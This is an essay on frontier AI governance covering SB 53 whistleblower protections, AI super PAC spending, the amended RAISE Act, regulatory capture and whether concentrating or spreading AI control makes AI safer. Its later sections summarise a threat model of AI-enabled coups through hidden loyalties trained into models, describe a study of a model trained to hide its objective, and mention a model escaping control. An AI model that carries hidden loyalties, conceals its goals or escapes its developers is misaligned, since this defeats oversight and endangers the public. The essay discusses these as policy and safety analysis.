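California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, has protected some lab employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that it has broken the law's other requirements. It also may not use a contract to stop such reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

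An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters in disputes like those at OpenAI because the company, which holds the records, has to explain its decision.

The protection has several gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on more general laws, and contractors are left out.
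- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many serious problems, including most break-ins by AI agents, would fall short.
- Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The law does not protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators.

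If OpenAI fired Korbak over his messages to METR, SB 53 would probably not protect him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. He would have a better claim if he could show that a warning to his own managers had contributed to the firing.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a lab that breaks its own rules. But a lab that weakens its framework, as several have, reduces what its employees can report as a violation.

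Other laws offer limited protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but building a dangerous model is often legal, so a warning about one may not be covered. Federal law protects staff at listed companies who report securities fraud. An employee of Anthropic or SpaceX who believed the company had misled investors about a model's dangers might therefore be better protected than one who warned only about the dangers.

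### When the staff chose the chief executive

OpenAI's employees have used their full power once, in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board restored Altman. No lab's staff are known to have made a comparable threat to stop a release or to get more compute for safety research.

Many of the employees may have thought that a sudden collapse would scatter a careful team among less careful companies, so they were not necessarily choosing speed over safety. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving. Whatever their reasons, they overruled the only people who had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive in the name of the mission. Six months later, as Sutskever and Leike left, insiders said the safety teams were increasingly losing confidence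 in Altman, according to The Decoder.

The threat worked because almost the whole staff wanted the same thing and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Safety researchers who want to delay a profitable model are a minority, and few competitors would hire an entire lab in order to slow down. For a similar threat to work, their colleagues would also have to be willing to lose money, and many of them now own stock worth far more than it was in 2023.

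## Firms and founders shaping the rules

A law could stop a lab when its employees cannot, but labs and their investors try to influence which laws pass and what they contain. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. An industry can also capture a rule by weakening it.

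Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, and it can fail or serve the public. Expert advice gives officials facts they lack, such as how long it takes to test a model. A company may also sincerely support a rule that helps it. For example, a lab that already pays for careful testing gains when the law makes its competitors pay too, but it may also want the law because it fears an accident.

Motives are hard to observe, so it is more useful to examine the rule itself. Two questions help:

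- Does the rule burden competitors more than its safety benefit requires?
- Would experts with nothing to gain propose it?

A law requiring every AI developer to employ 50 safety researchers would be badly designed, because it would ruin small companies whose models endanger nobody. When companies weaken a rule, their competitors may also benefit, while the public is harmed. A useful test in that case is whether disinterested experts would have removed the requirement.

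### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent money on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| Network | Known backers | What it wants |
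|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, among others | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's own groups | Meta | State politicians who favour the AI industry |

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

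Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. The same month, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The $65 million is planned spending rather than a total from filings, and it is separate from the $79 million spent on congressional races.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

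Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, its largest outlay on a competitive race, but Graham lost in November. Stan reports that in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Many Republicans did badly that night, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from that of party. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

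The spending may still influence politicians who were not its targets. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs have much of their power in Congress because lawmakers fear them. A legislator considering an AI bill now knows that the bill could attract $8 million in hostile advertising. But Bores's campaign shows that the other side may spend more.

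### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
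| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban, but developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Companies had asked for some of these changes. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and hurt smaller companies. Its sponsors replied that it did not cover small companies. OpenAI had been urging states to harmonise their rules, and Hochul reportedly proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with language from California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version she signed.

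California's law, SB 53, was itself a compromise. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before it passed, and technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere. New York copied SB 53, so it also adopted the results of lobbying in California.

This doesn't prove that the companies' requests caused the changes. Hochul had another reason to match California. President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his administration complained mainly that companies faced different rules in different states.

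The higher revenue threshold doesn't look like an attempt to keep competitors out, since it exempts smaller companies. Removing the ban on dangerous releases is harder to judge. A disinterested lawyer might have wanted to clarify the vague standard of "unreasonable risk", but the amended law dropped the ban altogether. The smaller fines have even less to do with safety. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would earn the new maximum fine in about 23 minutes and the old one in less than four hours, so neither would be much of a deterrent.

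### What the labs asked Congress for

The federal proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would override (pre-empt) at least some state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal and found that it specified pre-emption in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress had enacted pre-emption first, the labs would have been free of state rules before any federal rules worked.

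In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in SB 53.

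Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would owe no deference to the department or outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how that might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

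Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves and let the labs pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

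This draft would have burdened Anthropic's competitors very little. It was too weak, and the critics Hashim quotes, none of whom works for a lab, would have written it differently. Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, required outside evaluators, but it also set standards and licensing requirements for them. Hashim thought parts of Anthropic's draft were better, including its rules on lab security and on AI that automates AI research.

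An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Amodei's November proposal

Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November was stricter than the October draft. Lifland (2026) responded to it for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group has strong views about AI's dangers but sells no models, so its response is useful for the second question of the capture test.

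| Proposal | Who bears the burden | AI Futures Project's view |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Every covered lab, but smaller ones more heavily | Supports it |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or outsiders they license | Every covered lab, but smaller ones more heavily | Supports it |
| Government power to block releases, training or internal use | Labs with the most dangerous models | Supports it, but expects disputed judgements |
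| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Labs that rely most on AI for research | Supports it, but wants a longer wait |

Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Its main complaint is therefore that Amodei asked for too little, which is evidence against the idea that he exaggerated the danger to justify burdening competitors. But this is only one group's opinion, and experts less worried about AI might reject the wait altogether.

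Amodei wants the wait to apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and whether that would help Anthropic depends on how the phrase is defined. If it means greater than the same lab's earlier models, a lab in second place would have to wait as long as the leader, and the leader could keep its advantage. If it means greater than any model in the industry, only the leader would wait, and the others could catch up. The second definition would be much harder to explain as self-interest, but it would do less to slow the lagging labs, which may be less careful.

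Amodei demands a "well-defined administrative process" before the government blocks a model. Such a process would also benefit Anthropic, whose models the government withdrew in June without a published standard. But almost any fair procedure would benefit Anthropic, and other labs would get the same protection.

### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argues big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

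His point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose compliance costs each lab $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, even though the smaller company might pose less danger.

The custom models are a weaker example. Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz (2026) describes it, would cover a model only if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company adapting a model for an insurer would meet neither condition. If the November plan keeps that scope, most of the companies Sacks wants to protect would be exempt.

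Sacks had raised a better objection in October, when he warned that the draft bill's 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed threshold without being near the frontier. A regulator could raise the threshold over time, but that carries its own risk because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards.

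The best reply to Sacks is that Amodei has asked for several things a company seeking capture would normally avoid. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also argues that a lab that complies should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. An industry that writes its own rules usually wants a single weak standard that protects it from lawsuits.

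This reply depends on what Anthropic later asks Congress to pass. Its draft bill from six weeks before the essay would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The change since then may be a real change of mind or a response to bad publicity, and the text of the next draft will be better evidence of which it is than the essay.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before, and wrote that it had advocated regulation anyway. The rule's content matters more than his sincerity. In Gan's race model, a slowdown by all labs raises their joint payoff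 and lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a lab's self-interest doesn't show that the slowdown is bad for the public.

OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with Brockman's political donations. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for requiring labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Brockman has also been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. The two positions would be consistent if he wanted a single national law with strict limits for the most powerful systems, but Leading the Future's best-known campaign opposed a legislator who had tried to regulate those systems.

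### Private standards and political threats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, but no agency oversees the labs' new body, so no regulator could correct standards that suited its founders.

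Companies may also face punishment for taking safety seriously. In September 2026 Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against labs that tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating possible harm to consumers from AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced the investigation the morning after he attended the signing of the White House Accord, and joined Trump's AI task force days later.

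An investigation into consumer harm could make AI safer. But Austin notes that the Accord seemed to let the labs meet and agree on safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, while the commission remained free to prosecute them for agreements the administration disliked. A joint slowdown is the agreement most likely to get the labs into trouble. One commission official described its attitude as "We need to win this SI race absolutely".

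Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation as risks to investors, and warns that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections however the courts rule. That risk gives shareholders a financial reason to want the company to keep quiet about safety.

Fear of political punishment may also explain the weakest parts of Anthropic's October draft. Hashim attributes them to the company's desire to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. If courts owed officials no deference, a president would find it harder to punish a lab for its opinions, but an honest regulator would also find it harder to stop a dangerous model. A law could reduce this conflict by stating in advance the grounds for blocking a model and letting the order take effect at once, with a quick appeal to a court.

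## Would spreading control make AI safer

"Spreading" or "democratising" control can mean adding labs, giving more people a say over each lab, or widening access to models. These changes can happen separately and can have opposite effects on safety. For example, a law that lets officials block a dangerous model gives more people a say over each lab, but it creates no new labs and may leave the public with fewer models to use.

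Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase "democratising AI" to mean giving more people access to AI, a role in developing it, a share of its profits or a say in its governance. They warn against treating easier access as shared governance. Millions of people could download the weights of Meta's Llama models, for example, but Mark Zuckerberg decided whether to release more, and users had no vote when Meta kept its next model closed.

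### The case for few hands

Most arguments for concentrated control are really arguments for having few labs, on the grounds that fewer labs would race less, reach agreements more easily, guard their models better and make fewer careless releases.

In most race models, risk rises with the number of labs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies but doubts that the effect would be large. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain several labs without merging them. Competition also gives labs a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research. A merger might even speed up the race with China, which could respond by merging its own labs.

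Agreements get harder to reach as the number of parties grows. Suppose a slowdown would benefit everyone and needs every lab's signature, but each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The deal fails 27% of the time with three labs and 65% of the time with ten. But having few parties doesn't guarantee agreement. The UN Security Council has only five members with a veto, and they regularly block one another's resolutions.

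The effect on security is less clear. A thief needs to break into only one lab to steal a model's weights, so every extra lab is another chance to find weak defences. A single project would also have more money and government help for security. But it would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects that other states would attack it earlier and harder. Merging the labs would therefore do more to stop ordinary criminals than to stop China.

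### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the argument about careless releases a mathematical form in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge what that is. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

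Suppose n labs each have a model whose weights nobody should release, and each lab has a chance p of wrongly releasing them. If the labs make their mistakes independently, all n withhold the weights with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five labs and a 5% chance of error at each, that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

If the same five decision-makers must instead vote and accept the majority's decision, a wrongful release requires at least three of them to make the same mistake.

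| Number of decision-makers | Risk if any one can release alone | Risk if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 37% | 0.003% |

The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to worry about adding labs that can each release a model alone, but adding voters to a single lab's decision makes a wrongful release less likely. Vetoes are riskier than votes because one person's mistake is enough to block a good release. If five people each have a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block a good release 23% of the time.

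Labs can reduce the problem without voting or even talking to one another, by demanding stronger evidence of a benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues measure benefits in units of the typical error in an actor's estimate. In their example, with two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

The table probably exaggerates both the danger of many labs and the safety of a vote, because real labs don't make mistakes independently. They hire one another's researchers and use some of the same outside evaluators. If they all made the same mistakes, five labs would be no more likely than one to release a dangerous model, and a vote among them wouldn't reduce the risk.

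A vote among frontier labs would also exclude researchers who refuse to build frontier models. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is biased towards going ahead.

Critics of the unilateralist's curse usually object that people who acted alone have often been right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a wider group might have supported Ellsberg. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that acting alone is mostly harmful.

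The objection is strong when an employee reveals a lab's safety failure, because colleagues and officials can then check the claim. It is much weaker for open weights, which nobody can take back after release.

### The case against few hands

A single group's mistakes are harder to correct. Every group in the table has the same 5% chance of error, but a merged project with a 30% chance would be more dangerous than five labs at 5% each. Nobody could know beforehand how high a merged project's chance of error would be.

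Konwinski summarizes the general argument as "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He says that medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. The response to the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 supports his argument, since outside researchers got Anthropic to drop the concealment within a day. But aviation also learned from crashes, none of which ended aviation. Error correction works less well for a mistake that kills the people who would have corrected it, or for a model that has already escaped its developers' control.

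A single project would also face less outside scrutiny. Forethought points out that competing labs have both the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it. Governments have hidden secret projects even from senior politicians. Harry Truman did not learn about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until he went from vice president to president of the United States.

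### Seizing power with AI

The gravest argument against concentration is that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. AI that could do their work would remove that check. The report describes three ways this could happen:

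- A head of state or a lab's chief executive replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
- Someone trains a hidden loyalty into a model, which then spreads through the army and the civil service as copies and successors of it take over more work.
- A few people keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or develop weapons.

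No one has done any of this, and the argument concerns AI that could run much of a government or an army, but parts of the argument can already be tested. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to hide its objective. Three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only send the model requests did not. Ordinary customers would therefore be unlikely to find a hidden loyalty.

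Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. If armies are limited in the same way, judges and legislators would have time to notice a leader replacing soldiers with machines. This is less reassuring if a leader can order an army to adopt AI quickly, or if a takeover relies mainly on hacking.

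The three kinds of dispersal would help to different degrees. More labs would make it harder for one group to hold all the strongest models, but each new lab is another place where someone could plot a coup. Wider access would reduce any one group's advantage but give the same tools to other plotters. Giving more people a say over each lab has the fewest drawbacks here. Davidson and colleagues' recommendations include rules against using AI to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several bodies that can check one another, none of which requires a new lab or open weights.

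### If dangerous models spread anyway

Kapoor and colleagues think the debate about access is nearly settled, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to build resilience, the ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. The six or seven months before open-weight models catch up are useful only if people spend them repairing their software.

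Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A hospital can repair its software before attackers arrive, but a city can't do much in six months to prepare for an engineered virus. Resilience also helps little if a lab loses control of a model it never released.

Access can also disappear quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of the June export ban, which applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anyone using those models to defend computer systems lost access when attackers did.

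### Five proposals

Reformers who want to change who controls AI often propose very different kinds of dispersal.

| Proposal | Number of labs | People with a say over each lab | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | The same, or one more if it is very large | The same | More for researchers |
| International laboratory | One more, or far fewer if it replaces the others | More governments | Depends on its members |
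| Single national project | Fewer | More officials, fewer outsiders | Probably less |
| Binding common rules | The same, unless costs drive some out | More, through regulators and courts | Less for the riskiest models |
| Public seats on boards | The same | More | The same |

Public compute means chips that a government pays for and researchers share. The United States has run a pilot called the National AI Research Resource since 2024, and California's SB 53 created a group to design a public computing cluster. Britain fully opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025. Marciniak sees the purpose as letting independent researchers test AI companies' claims without relying on those companies. He warns that free cloud credits from the companies can steer research towards subjects that suit their platforms.

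The main objection to public compute is that there is too little of it. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, an amount Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX about every three days. Konwinski wants a larger "research commons" with frontier-scale compute, funded by governments, donors and companies, but concedes that it could not match the biggest labs' budgets. He hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards ideas the labs have overlooked. Even a modest cluster could support studies of open-weight models, though it would not let anyone inspect a closed one.

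Supporters of an international AI laboratory usually have in mind CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states own together. The nearest thing so far is RAISE, a European Union pilot that began in November 2025 with €107 million to pool computing power, data and researchers for science, but it doesn't build frontier models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that CERN is the wrong comparison because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial. It points instead to Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global system of communications satellites, as evidence that countries can share a strategically valuable technology.

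The countries and companies that lead in AI have little reason to give up control of it. Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that an international project might take years to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired staff from nearly 200 countries. A new laboratory would also add another competitor to the race unless it replaced the existing labs.

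A single national project would merge a country's leading labs under its government. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but the leading American labs are still separate companies. Forethought's best guess is that such a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, though the group calls this very uncertain. It reasoned partly that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing between separate companies. Two years later, the main federal instrument is a voluntary accord, which makes keeping the labs separate look worse than Forethought hoped. But officials have punished a lab for its safety limits, so a project they ran might not be more careful.

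Bostrom prefers to keep the labs private and open their shares to investors everywhere. He compares this arrangement with a US national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the 4.2% of the world's people who live in the United States shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

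That comparison covers ownership, but votes can be far more concentrated than ownership. One version of Bostrom's plan includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. A founder holding 1% of the company in such shares would have 91% of the votes if all other shares had one vote each. Since he wrote the plan, SpaceX and Anthropic have both sold shares to the public, and their founders have kept control.

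Binding common rules would keep the labs separate but apply the same limits to all of them. American microbiologists did something similar without a law in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genes combined from different organisms) until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines. For AI, the European Union, California and New York have binding laws, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety, and Dario Amodei's November plan is still a proposal. The main objection is that national rules don't bind labs in other countries, so foreign labs could catch up. Under common rules, a regulator's mistake would also affect every lab at once.

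The last proposal would put representatives of the public on the labs' boards. No leading American lab lets the public elect a director, not even those overseen by a nonprofit or a trust. Some companies in other industries go further, such as large German companies, where employees elect up to half of the supervisory board.

It is hard to decide who should represent the public on a lab's board. If the government appoints the directors, they may serve the government, as the Chinese state's board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary suggests. If ordinary people elect them, labs and political groups could spend heavily on the elections. One or two public directors could also be outvoted every time, though they would see documents that outsiders don't.

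### Changing only the voters

Suppose the five leading American companies keep the same staff, contracts and competitors, and only the people who elect their directors change. This thought experiment can separate the effect of who votes from the effect of how many labs there are.

If ordinary shareholders controlled AI companies, the companies might not become much more cautious, judging by the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting. Employees with control might do more to protect colleagues who report dangers, but many own stock that gains from fast growth.

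The American public looks more cautious than either group, at least in the autumn 2026 polls that Austin cites. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

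These figures don't show how much people would give up for safety. The question about a pause also mentioned data centres, which some people oppose because of noise or electricity bills. More importantly, the poll questions were about rules for the whole industry. Someone who wants every lab to pause could reasonably vote against a pause at one lab if its competitors would take its customers.

Boards elected by the public would therefore probably differ most on decisions that would barely set a lab back in the race. They might require a model's safety report to be published before the model is released, which xAI did not do with Grok 4. They might pay for more research on whether chatbots make people dependent, and they would have less reason to hide embarrassing test results. Holding back a finished model for six months would be much harder for them, because Anthropic, for example, would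 still owe its suppliers the same minimum payments. They also could not overrule an export ban.

The experiment's result changes if the same public elects the boards of all five companies. Those voters would lose nothing when a customer moved from Claude to ChatGPT, and they would bear the harm from an accident at any of the labs. They could slow all five together, which would remove much of the reason to race without merging the labs. Chinese labs would remain outside the arrangement, and voters who feared them might still choose to move fast. American antitrust law would also be an obstacle, since it generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.
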